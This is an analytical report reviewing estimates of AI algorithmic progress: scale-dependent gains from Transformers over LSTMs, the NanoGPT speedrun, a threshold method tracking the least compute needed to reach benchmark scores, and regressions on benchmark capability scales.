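| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the model runs | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some earlier ones | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three changes compute-independent and the last two compute-dependent, but the results fit these labels only loosely. The last two improved with model size, but neither became useful, and the combined gain from the first three fell by half. The runs also stopped far short of convergence, which takes the larger model about 600,000 steps. One entry is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of the gain, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger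 model (3.42 against 3.54), which should have given a gain of at least 1. The experiment compared only two model sizes, about a factor of two apart, so it is much weaker evidence for scale dependence than the LSTM comparison.

### From small runs to a total of 3,360×

The team extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a large 2023 training budget. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Kaplan-style Transformers accounts for a 352× gain, and the switch to Chinchilla's rule contributes a further 3.7×. Changes whose value does not depend on scale contribute 2.6×, which is about the product of the measured 1.33× and the 2× for mixture of experts. Together, these gains multiply to roughly 3,360×, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

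The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930×, and the conference abstract still does. The current abstract gives no total and says more cautiously that the team can account for "the majority of efficiency gains". Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, 6,930× is 2.2× a year and the revised 3,360× is 2.1×, so the revision makes little difference to the yearly rate.

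The team compares this with 2.83× a year from Ho and colleagues and concludes that a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. The comparison is inexact because Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000× covers only 2014 to 2023, and spread over eleven years it is 2.5× a year. If their rate of 2.83× held for all eleven years, the total would be about 93,000×, and the unexplained factor would be 28. However, the 3,360× leaves out better datasets and tokenizers, and multiplying in the team's allowances for them (3× and 1.6×) gives about 16,000×. The difference between the two studies is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

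Most of that uncertainty comes from the extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and Llama 2 70B has about 2,400 times as many. Epoch AI notes that all the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the LSTM curve by a factor of more than 100,000. Even the 29× figure seems to need some extrapolation, because on the fitted curve an LSTM would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach that loss.

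Small errors in the exponents change the total enormously over such a distance. The team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the curves fixed to the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponent and left the other coefficient alone, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The second range is less informative because that method also changes the predicted loss where the team has measurements. As yearly rates, the ranges narrow to 1.8× to 2.6× and 1.3× to 3.8×.

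Tuning is a larger concern than the statistical error in the fits, which is much smaller than 25%. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings at each size might improve the LSTM's exponent and shrink the total. The team points out that researchers long considered plain gradient descent unsuitable for Transformers, until recent work found settings that nearly closed the gap. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, so they could not measure gains that appear only with longer text.

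The 2× allowance for mixture of experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites one scaling study that found a gain of 7× over ordinary Transformers at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰. Both found that the gain increases with compute. A reader commenting on the paper's announcement, *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, estimates 3× to 6× from a third study and argues that most comparisons understate the benefit because the two designs need different amounts of data. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total to about 11,800× but the yearly rate to only 2.3×.

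### Progress measured from a fixed starting point

When an algorithm's compute savings depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the reference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in how much compute developers spend on them. Their efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×, a growth rate of zero. The zero growth rate assumes that mixture of experts saves the same 2× at every scale, which Forethought's sources dispute.

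Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a similar example to criticise the eight-month halving time. Suppose Transformers were *N* times as efficient as LSTMs in 2018 and 10*N* times as efficient by 2025, only because training runs grew. A study that uses the old method as its reference would find a further 10× of algorithmic progress, about 1.4× a year, although nobody had invented anything new. Byrnes guesses that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule, have saved less than 10× in total.

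He goes too far in calling the eight-month figure mostly an artefact of the method. Someone who wants to know how much compute the 2012 recipe would need to match a 2023 model should count the Transformer's growing advantage, because the saving is real. The figure becomes misleading in forecasts that assume researchers would keep finding savings at the same rate if training runs stopped growing. Ho and colleagues' data can't show whether they would.

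The first version of the paper also estimated progress at a fixed scale. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total gain was 155×, compared with 21,400× when compute followed its historical growth up to 2025. Forethought spreads both gains over 2017 to 2025 and gets doubling times of about 13 and 7 months, respectively. Gundlach dates the 155× gain to 2012–2023, which makes the doubling time about 18 months, or 1.58× a year. Most of the 155× gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

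This lower rate is an uncertain forecast for a world with fixed compute, because the historical record contains only two large scale-dependent changes. Some commenters on the announcement took those changes as a sign that progress without more compute would be slow, while others replied that nobody knows what a third change would do. Forethought adds that larger runs may reveal useful methods that look worthless in small ones, so research that starts from today's scale might find more than the past record suggests.

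### A contest with a fixed loss and a nearly fixed model

The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the target loss at 3.28 and limits the model to about 124 million parameters per token. In 2026 Gundlach analysed the contest's records and estimated a gain of about 1.6× a year. The first table of this report gives 6.5× a year for the same records, and almost all of the difference comes from the dates used.

Both figures start from a total gain of about 30×. The higher one spreads that gain over the 22 months of the contest, while Gundlach gets 1.6× a year by spreading it over the seven years from GPT-2 in 2019 to 2026. His period is the right one if entrants were mostly applying methods that the field had accumulated since 2019. But if they invented many of the methods during the contest, progress was faster than 1.6× a year, at least for models of this size. We can't tell which is true from the records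 alone, although the contest's rapid early gains look more like catching up with existing knowledge.

Gundlach also checked whether the records reflect better algorithms or faster code. He used AI models to estimate how many operations each record run used and found that nearly all of the saving came from fewer operations. Faster execution contributed only about 1.1×. But the starting code was already highly optimised in 2024, so faster code may have mattered more in earlier years.

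The contest holds the training data fixed. To include better data, Gundlach adds a factor of about 10 from replications of GPT-2 on newer educational web text, which raises the total to about 300×, or 2.2× a year. This total combines two different measures. The 30× is the reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed loss, while the data factor is the reduction needed to reach a fixed score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings. The newer text may resemble that test more closely than it resembles language in general. Part of the data factor also comes from using data better, for instance by avoiding the many passes over the same text that OpenAI probably made when training GPT-2.

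Some of the tricks may work only for small models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said he does not expect certain innovations to scale, and entrants tune settings for one model and target. Gains in the contest's track for a larger model were only slightly smaller, and Gundlach found no sign of strong scale dependence in either track. His own experiments predict a gain of 2.85× between 2019 and 2023, while the speedrun rate implies 6.8×. He suspects the gap comes from a mixture of over-tuning, tricks that do not transfer, and inventions the experiments missed.

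The speedrun's 1.6× a year is close to the 1.58× from the experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but I don't think the agreement means much. The experimental figure comes mostly from the switch to Transformers, and the speedrun begins after that switch.

| Loss-based estimate | Total gain | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation and scaling experiments, 2023 compute | 3,360× | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| The same, with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP (first version) | 155× | 2012–2023 | 1.6× |
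| NanoGPT speedrun | About 30× | 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
| NanoGPT speedrun, with better data | About 300× | 2019–2026 | 2.2× |
| Ho and colleagues, regression on published models | 22,000× | 2014–2023 | 3.0× |

### How much of the gap scale dependence can explain

Even with the same metric, loss-based estimates therefore range from about 1.6× to 3× a year, or up to 6.5× if the speedrun's own dates are the right ones for calculating the annual rate. The size of the training runs, the reference method and the choice of dates account for much of that spread.

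If each benchmark score corresponds to a single loss, benchmark-based estimates also depend on scale. In the LSTM comparison, the saving would be 7.9× at the score corresponding to a loss of 5.3 and 29× at the score corresponding to a loss of 4.4. Studies of recent large models can therefore find faster progress than studies of older small ones, whether they measure loss or benchmark scores. Scale dependence can explain why studies of different models disagree, but not why loss-based and benchmark-based estimates would differ for the same models.

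Scale dependence is also probably too weak to explain the benchmark figures alone. The Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs adds about 1.63× a year, while the gap between 3× and 16× a year is a factor of more than 5. Nearly all the models in Scher's data are already Transformers, so that advantage should hardly appear there. His method also tracks the shrinking training runs needed to reach a fixed score, whereas scale dependence produces rising gains when runs grow. Later changes might be scale-dependent too. Forethought thinks this is likely for the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, but finds no conclusive evidence.

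Epoch AI also points out that capabilities kept improving over the year before its 2026 review, although training compute grew little. This would be unexpected if scale-dependent methods were the cause, and Epoch AI considers better data more likely.

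## Tracking the cheapest model that passes a benchmark score

The threshold method gives the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. The researcher picks a benchmark score and tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach it so far, which requires neither a scaling law nor new training runs. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for one level of image recognition performance. In the MIRI study, Scher did it for a series of increasing scores, using language models released between March 2023 and September 2025.

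### How the method works

Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database of models, after correcting a few entries that looked wrong. He kept only the models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates "Confident" or "Likely". He measured capability with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. At the time, the index was a simple average of ten tests of science, mathematics, programming, instruction-following and the use of software tools.

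Scher set a threshold every five points, from 5 to 65, and treated each one separately. At the 30-point threshold, for example, he took every model that scored at least 30 and ordered them by release date. The earliest model set the first record, however much compute it used. A later model set a new record only if it used less compute than every earlier model in this group. He then plotted the logarithm of only the record-setters' compute against their release dates and fitted a straight line.

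Suppose four models reach 30 points on a benchmark in one year. The January model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the March one 4 × 10²⁴, the May one 6 × 10²⁴ and the September one 10²⁴. The May model is excluded because it used more compute than the March one. A line fitted to the other three falls by about 1.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 27.

Anything that lets a later model reach the score with less pre-training compute counts as progress here, including post-training and training on a stronger model's outputs.

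### Twelve rates

The 65-point threshold had only one record-setter, so it has no slope. The table below gives the results for the other twelve. The sixth column shows how much each rate changes when Scher leaves out one record-setter at a time, and the last column shows the weight he gave each threshold in his average.

| Score | Models that reach it | Record-setters | Dates of first and last record | Rate per year | Range with one record-setter left out | Weight |
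|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 | 16× | 9× to 22× | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× | 5 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 11× | 8× to 13× | 8 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 9× | 8× to 33× | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 | 210× | 50× to 320× | 9 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 | 17× | 14× to 26× | 8 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× | 8 |
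| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 17× | 8.5× to 17,000× | 8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025–Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 2× | None | 0 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 11× | None | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 6× | None | 0 |

The extreme values come from short periods. At 45 points, the records run from 17 February to 10 September 2025, and the fitted line falls by a factor of about 300 over those seven months. Extrapolating to a full year gives 30,000×, but nobody has observed a drop that large in the compute needed for a fixed score. The 2× at 50 points comes from two models that appeared five weeks apart. Their estimated compute differs by about 7%, far less than the likely error in either estimate.

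The twelve rates are also based on overlapping sets of models. A model that scores 52 passes every threshold from 5 to 50, so one very cheap model can set price records at many of them. The last record is dated 15 July 2025 at 15, 20 and 25 points, and 10 September 2025 at every threshold from 30 to 50, so probably only two models set the last records at these eight of the twelve thresholds.

GPT-4 is the first model on the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20 points because the data contain hardly any weak early models. It scored 21.5, far above the lowest thresholds. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 and would have been a fairer starting point for the 5-point line, but Epoch AI has no compute estimate for it. Starting from a model that scores well above the threshold makes the later fall in compute look larger.

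*Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes faster rates at harder thresholds in image recognition. Scher's data show this pattern only loosely. He repeated the exercise with thresholds one point apart and concluded that high scores do seem to have faster rates, but that some lower scores have fast rates too.

### From twelve rates to 16× and 60×

Scher's median slope is between 1.20 and 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, which gives the 16× figure. The weighted mean is 1.76, which gives the 60× figure (57× before rounding).

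He averaged the logarithms because a few huge factors would otherwise dominate the average. Averaging the yearly factors themselves with the same weights gives about 3,600×.

He chose the weights by judgement. He gave more weight to thresholds with many record-setters, because one unusual model distorts their results less, and less weight to the 5- and 10-point thresholds because of the missing early models. He gave no weight to thresholds of 50 points and above.

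Most of the difference between 16× and 60× comes from the 45-point threshold. Removing it from the weighted mean cuts 57× to about 25×, and removing the 25-point threshold as well cuts it to 17×. The remaining seven weighted thresholds therefore agree fairly well with the median. The median is the better summary, because 60× describes the data only if the two steepest lines are reliable.

Scher's own estimate differs from both numbers. He put catch-up progress at about 20× for the past couple of years and the year ahead, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. He reached this by weighing his results against earlier studies, and treated the slower fall in the cost of running models as a small reason to go lower. He had previously believed 3×, and later said he should have known this was too low because it covers only pre-training.

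### How much depends on single models

The method rests on very few data points, so Scher tested the effect of removing each one. He removed one record-setter, recalculated the records (a model that had narrowly missed one might now set it) and refitted the line, then put the model back and removed the next.

Excluding the 10-point threshold, which has only three record-setters, the slowest resulting rate was about 8× a year. The finding that compute at a fixed score fell much faster than 3× a year therefore does not depend on any single model.

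The high ends of the ranges are less reassuring. Removing one model raises the rate from 26× to 9,500× at 35 points, and from 17× to 17,000× at 40 points. Both lines start with a model from 20 January 2025. Without it, they presumably start with Grok 3, an xAI model that came out four weeks later and used far more compute. The lines are then steep because they start high and cover only seven months.

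Scher pointed out a similar problem at 45 points, where Grok 3 sets the first record. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is in the same group and took roughly a tenth of the compute. The drop happened because xAI had used more compute than that score required, not because algorithms improved tenfold in a week.

Small differences in score can also determine which models are included. Scher left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the 50-point group because its unrounded score was 49.9, although the company's website gave it as 50.

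Leaving out one model at a time can't reveal an error that many models share. For instance, if most of the later models had been tuned for the tests, removing any one of them would barely change the estimate.

### The argument over starting models

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the results came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. He thought Meta and xAI had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so he was not surprised that later models matched theirs with less compute. He suggested reporting one rate for catching up with Meta's and xAI's models and another for catching up with OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, because a single rate describes neither.

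Scher replied that Llama 3.1 405B sets a record at only one threshold, 25 points, and is not the most influential model there. Grok 3 has more effect, but the 45-point line is still extremely steep without it. He also noted that neither model sets a record at 30, 35 or 40 points, where the rates are 17× to 26×. When he reran the analysis without either model, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

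Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong. But he thought it telling that the weighted mean changed so much when effectively one model dropped out, so he preferred the median. His distinction still holds, though. Someone who wants to know how quickly others will match a very efficient new model shouldn't use a rate that partly measures how inefficient an earlier one was.

Scher also varied which compute estimates he accepted.

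| Models included | Weighted mean, per year | Median, per year |
|---|---|---|
| "Confident" and "Likely" estimates (main result) | 57× | 16× |
| "Confident" estimates only | 47× | 13× |
| All models with a compute estimate | 55× | 70× |
| Main result without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 | 44× | 16× |
| Models from July 2024 onwards | 71× | 17× |

The median can be less stable than the weighted mean. With all compute estimates included, Grok 4 sets the first record at the 50, 55, 60 and 65-point thresholds, where the rates range from about 100 million× to 2.7 × 10¹⁶× a year. These four thresholds raise the median to 70×. The weighted mean is unaffected only because Scher gave them no weight.

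Shah took such results as evidence that the method is unreliable. The lines can only slope downwards, so the lowest possible answer is 1×, and the answers ranged from 1.15× to 10¹⁶× depending on choices that shouldn't matter much. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular number. But his starting estimate was 3×, and he argued that even the low end of the range is generally above that, so the data justify a large upward revision.

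The two disagreed less than the argument suggests. Shah also considered 3× too low for catch-up progress, and called rates of 16× to 26× reasonable or slightly high for the fall in compute needed to reach a benchmark score. He doubted that the score was a fair measure, because later models are more likely to have been tuned for the tests, to have been trained on the questions or to use more computation on each answer.

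### Scores and models missing from the data

For some models, especially older ones, Artificial Analysis published an estimated score and promised a proper evaluation later, but didn't explain where the estimate came from. One commenter thought this could be a serious problem because it affects the early part of the trend lines. Scher replied that the scores looked reasonable, and that starting the trend lines in July 2024, after which nearly all scores come from actual tests, gives similar results.

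Closed models are a harder problem because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no training compute, so many of their models are missing from the data. Scher gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first model in Grok 3's range of scores and may well have used less compute. If so, Grok 3 would never have set a record and the line would be flatter. Shah said he would usually expect missing models to have the opposite effect, making measured progress slower than true progress. That could happen if some of the missing models came out later than the first record-setter and took less compute than any model in the data. Both effects are plausible, and the data can't show which is larger.

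The ten tests also favour recent models, because two years earlier hardly anyone trained models to use tools, and nobody could tune a model for a test that didn't exist yet. Scher defends the index as a measure of what it costs to match a model on the tasks people care about now. He concedes that this differs from how much compute it takes to match a model's overall abilities.

### Why errors in compute make progress look faster

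Outsiders have to estimate most training compute from what developers disclose, and their estimates can be too high or too low. In an ordinary regression on all models, these errors roughly cancel. The threshold method keeps only models that set a new record for low compute, so it tends to drop later models whose compute was overestimated and keep those whose compute was underestimated, which pulls the fitted line down.

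Suppose ten models reach a score one after another, and each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so there is no progress. If estimates of their training compute are typically off by a factor of two, the lowest of the ten will on average be about a third of the true figure. If the models were released over seven months, that would look like progress of roughly 6× a year. Real differences in efficiency between developers have the same effect.

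The bias matters most over short periods. Most of the spurious fall happens once, when the first few underestimates appear, so over several years it would add little to the yearly rate. But the lines for scores of 30 to 45 points, which produce many of the high rates, all cover less than nine months. The bias is also smaller when true compute falls quickly, because new models then set records even if the estimates are slightly off.

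An error in the first model works differently. Overestimating its compute makes the line too steep, and underestimating it makes the line too flat.

Data errors can change the estimate greatly. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. He checked by hand several of the models that most influenced the trend lines and believes that no clearly wrong figure still sets a record, though he expects smaller errors to remain. A 2026 Epoch AI review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such figures could change them nearly tenfold.

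### A forecast and a moving index

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the model took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and it scored 65.9 in Scher's data. Scher used his own estimate to predict that, by 29 September 2026, the least compute used to train a model that scores 65 would be around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

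He offered to bet on it. Shah replied that settling a bet would take so much of his time that the stakes would have to be six or seven figures, and instead forecast about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. That would be a 12.7-fold drop in a year, so they disagreed by less than a factor of two.

Artificial Analysis then changed the index. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that early in 2026 the company dropped three of the ten tests that Scher had relied on: MMLU-Pro, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the programming test LiveCodeBench. The new version was much harder, and the best model scored 51 on it, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced more tests in June, and in August the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63. Taken literally,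 the forecast could not be tested on any model.

The scores of individual models show how far the scale moved.

| Model | Index in late 2025 | Version 4.0 | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 65.9 in Scher's data | 32.9 | 25.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 66 | 41 | Not compared |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Not yet released | 43 | 18.2 |

Raschka (2026) warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that differences between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. By November the company had moved to a fifth version with nine tests, and none of the original ten remained in its 2025 form.

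Scher's starting score of 65.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is doubtful too. It may belong to DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model from December 2025 that scored 66 on the old index. The ten test results for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* average about 57. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* also suggests a mix-up, because it puts the experimental model eight points below MiMo-V2-Flash on version 4.0, although the two supposedly tied on the old version. A mix-up would hardly affect the yearly rates, since Scher gave the highest thresholds no weight, but it would mean the forecast started about two months too early.

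One model still gives a rough answer. AIgazine's *Xiaomi's 309B MiMo-V2-Flash hits 66 on AI Index* reports that the model exactly matched the old threshold in December 2025. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives 15 billion active parameters (the ones the model uses for each token) and 27 trillion training tokens, which implies about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is only a third less than DeepSeek's model used and just outside Scher's interval, though MiMo-V2-Flash came nine months before the deadline.

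A better candidate is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 16 April 2026 and which has only 3 billion active parameters. It scores 43 on version 4.0, according to Doubleword's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*. MiMo-V2-Flash scores 41 on the same version in Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026), so the Qwen model would probably have passed 65 on the old index too.

Its training compute depends on how many tokens Alibaba trained it on. At 3 billion active parameters, Scher's central forecast corresponds to about 11 trillion tokens and Shah's to about 17 trillion. Scher estimated that training an earlier Qwen model with nearly the same number of active parameters took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the new one took about as much, the compute needed fell roughly fivefold. That decline is within both forecasts' intervals, slower than both central forecasts and faster than 3× a year. It is a lower limit, because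 a model trained with less compute may have passed the threshold between April and September.

The same figure shows how much a yearly rate depends on when the measurement stops. A fivefold fall in cost between September 2025 and April 2026 is a rate of about 18× a year. If no cheaper model appeared by the end of September 2026, the same fall would be a rate of 5× a year.

Small models kept improving over the summer. Willison (2026) notes that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 in August, one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. This is weak evidence about the forecast, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. If all 27 billion parameters are active, Scher's 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough for only about 1.2 trillion training tokens, less than a twentieth of what MiMo-V2-Flash used.

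## Several methods applied to the same benchmark data

The threshold results differ from the 2024 perplexity study in two ways. They use test scores instead of loss, and they track the models that reach each threshold with the least training compute instead of fitting an equation to all models. Applying different methods to the same scores helps separate the effects of these two differences. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes this possible with a scale built from 38 tests, and Mertens and colleagues do so with MMLU-Pro.

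### One scale from 38 tests

Because single tests saturate so quickly, Ho and colleagues gave each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and assumed that a model's score depends on the difference:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit more capable scores 73% if α = 1 and 95% if α = 3.

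They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models, leaving out models with results on three tests or fewer. The units are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

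The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it does not assume any link between compute and capability. The resulting scale predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, against 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a single hard science test. A single number misses some differences between models, though. For example, Claude models do better on a coding test, and worse on a test with images, than their estimated capability predicts.

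### From capability to a yearly rate

To measure algorithmic progress, the team assumed a straight-line relationship between capability and the natural logarithm of training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* is the return to compute under a fixed training recipe, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. A developer with a higher *b* reaches the same capability with less compute. The equation is based on the assumption that progress raises *b* without changing *k*, so a year of progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues say they lack the data to test this assumption.

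Developers increased compute and improved their recipes at the same time, so *k* is hard to estimate from a mixed set of models. The team instead estimated it within three families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), each with four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units.

They then subtracted *k* ln *F* from each model's capability to get its *b*. Among undistilled models at the capability frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would require ln *F* to rise by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 5.9. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

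The answer depends heavily on *k*, because *k* enters twice. A lower *k* leaves more of the growth in capability for better recipes to explain, and it also raises the amount of compute that each unit of that growth is worth. If capability grows by *g* units a year and ln *F* grows by *f*, then

ln(yearly gain) = *g*/*k* − *f*

The team's central result, together with *g* = 0.55, implies that *f* is about 1.5, or that compute grew 4.5× a year. This is in line with the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Whitfill and colleagues cite. Putting the other values of *k* into this formula closely reproduces the study's other results.

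| Where *k* comes from | *k* | Yearly gain in the study | Yearly gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 22× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× | 5.9× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 4.7× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 3.5× |
| All models with a compute estimate | 0.22 | 2.7× | 2.7× |

Almost all of the range from 2.7× to 20× therefore comes from uncertainty about how much capability a developer gets from more compute. The statistical uncertainty around each value widens the range to between 1× and 50×.

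Both extreme values of *k* are suspect. The 0.22 comes from a line through all models, old and new. Later models tend to be larger and to have better recipes, so this line attributes some of the gains from recipes to compute, and the team expects it to understate progress. The Llama 3.1 slope puzzled the team, who knew of no distillation that could explain it. Whitfill and colleagues point out that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the largest model may have had too little data to make full use of its size. This could partly explain the shallow slope.

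### Other methods on the same scale

Ho and colleagues tried several other approaches. When they added distilled models and a fourth model family, Qwen 2.5, to the data, their main result fell only slightly, from 6× to about 5×.

Switching to the models with the highest *b* at any given time, whatever their capability, raised the estimate from 6× to 9× a year. These are the most efficient models of their time, which is close to what the threshold method tracks. With *k* from all models, the same switch raised the estimate from 2.7× to 3.5×. The choice of models alone therefore multiplied the yearly rate by about 1.3 to 1.5.

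A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20×, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. Its coefficient on date was 0.37 units a year, which implies a *k* of about 0.12, as low as the one from Llama 3.1. Errors in the compute estimates could be one reason *k* is so low, because random error in a variable shrinks its estimated slope. The estimate is also open to Whitfill's objection that developers choose how much compute to use knowing how good their methods are.

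Finally, the team checked the rate directly, using a method similar to the MIRI study's, which tracked the model that passed each score with the least compute. They divided capability into bands 0.3 units wide, found the first model in each band, and fitted a line through later models that set new lows for compute. They excluded models too capable for a band, whereas the MIRI study considered any model above the score. Each of the ten bands they report contained six to twelve models.

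| Capability band | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 5× |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 3× |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 400× |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 300× |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 10× |
| 1.7 to 2.0 | 40× |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 20× |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 10× |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 2× |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 2× |

The median is 10×. The bands overlap, so neighbouring rates are based on many of the same models. Compute falls slowest in the two highest bands, which doesn't fit the idea that it always falls faster at harder levels. Ho and colleagues call the method "quite unreliable" and trust their main estimate slightly more.

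They also estimated how much capability rose each year among models trained with about the same compute. The median gain was 0.4 units, with a range of 0.1 to 1.6. At the average *k*, 0.4 units is equivalent to about an 11× increase in compute, close to the median for the bands.

The perplexity study's main equation, which related performance to scale and date, gave about 3×. The simple regression on the benchmark scale is roughly comparable and gave 20×. The perplexity study's direct comparisons of models with similar perplexity gave 1.7× to 2×, while the capability bands gave a median of 10×. With either method, the benchmark scale gives a rate five to seven times as high. The performance measure therefore seems to matter as well as the method, although the perplexity data stop in 2023 and the benchmark data run to 2025.

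### A regression on 809 models

The results on MMLU-Pro are much closer to 3×. Mertens and colleagues also used a regression that separates compute from release date, but they added a term for each developer:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + β log₁₀ *F* + period effect + developer effect + residual

Here *y* is the fraction of questions a model gets right, corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The three periods are October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. A period effect is the improvement in scores that all developers share, with compute and developer held constant. Dividing it by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, in orders of magnitude. The effect for the last period was 0.692 and β was 0.789, so the shared gain was 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×.

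Most of the data come from a leaderboard for open models run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and 770 of them derive from just 211 base models. The 809 data points therefore provide much less independent information about training compute than 809 different base models would. Differences in compute explain 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains unexplained after also accounting for period and developer effects.

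The gain averages 3.5× a year over the 1.6 years between period midpoints, or about 2.2× to 5.4× allowing only for the standard error of the period effect. All of the gain came by the middle period, so the rate was about 10× a year until early 2024, with no gain in the following nine months.

The result also depends on which models the regression includes. Mertens and colleagues report separate coefficients for each major developer, which the same formula converts into compute factors.

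| Models | β | Last period effect | Total gain | Per year, over 1.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5× | 3.5× |
| 122 from major developers | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| The 61 smaller of these | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| The 61 larger of these | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51× | 11× |

The period effects in the second and third rows are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The last row gives by far the fastest progress, mainly because β is low, just as a low *k* produced the fastest estimates on the combined scale. β may be low because compute adds less to the scores of large models, or because outside estimates of closed models' compute are inaccurate enough to flatten the slope.

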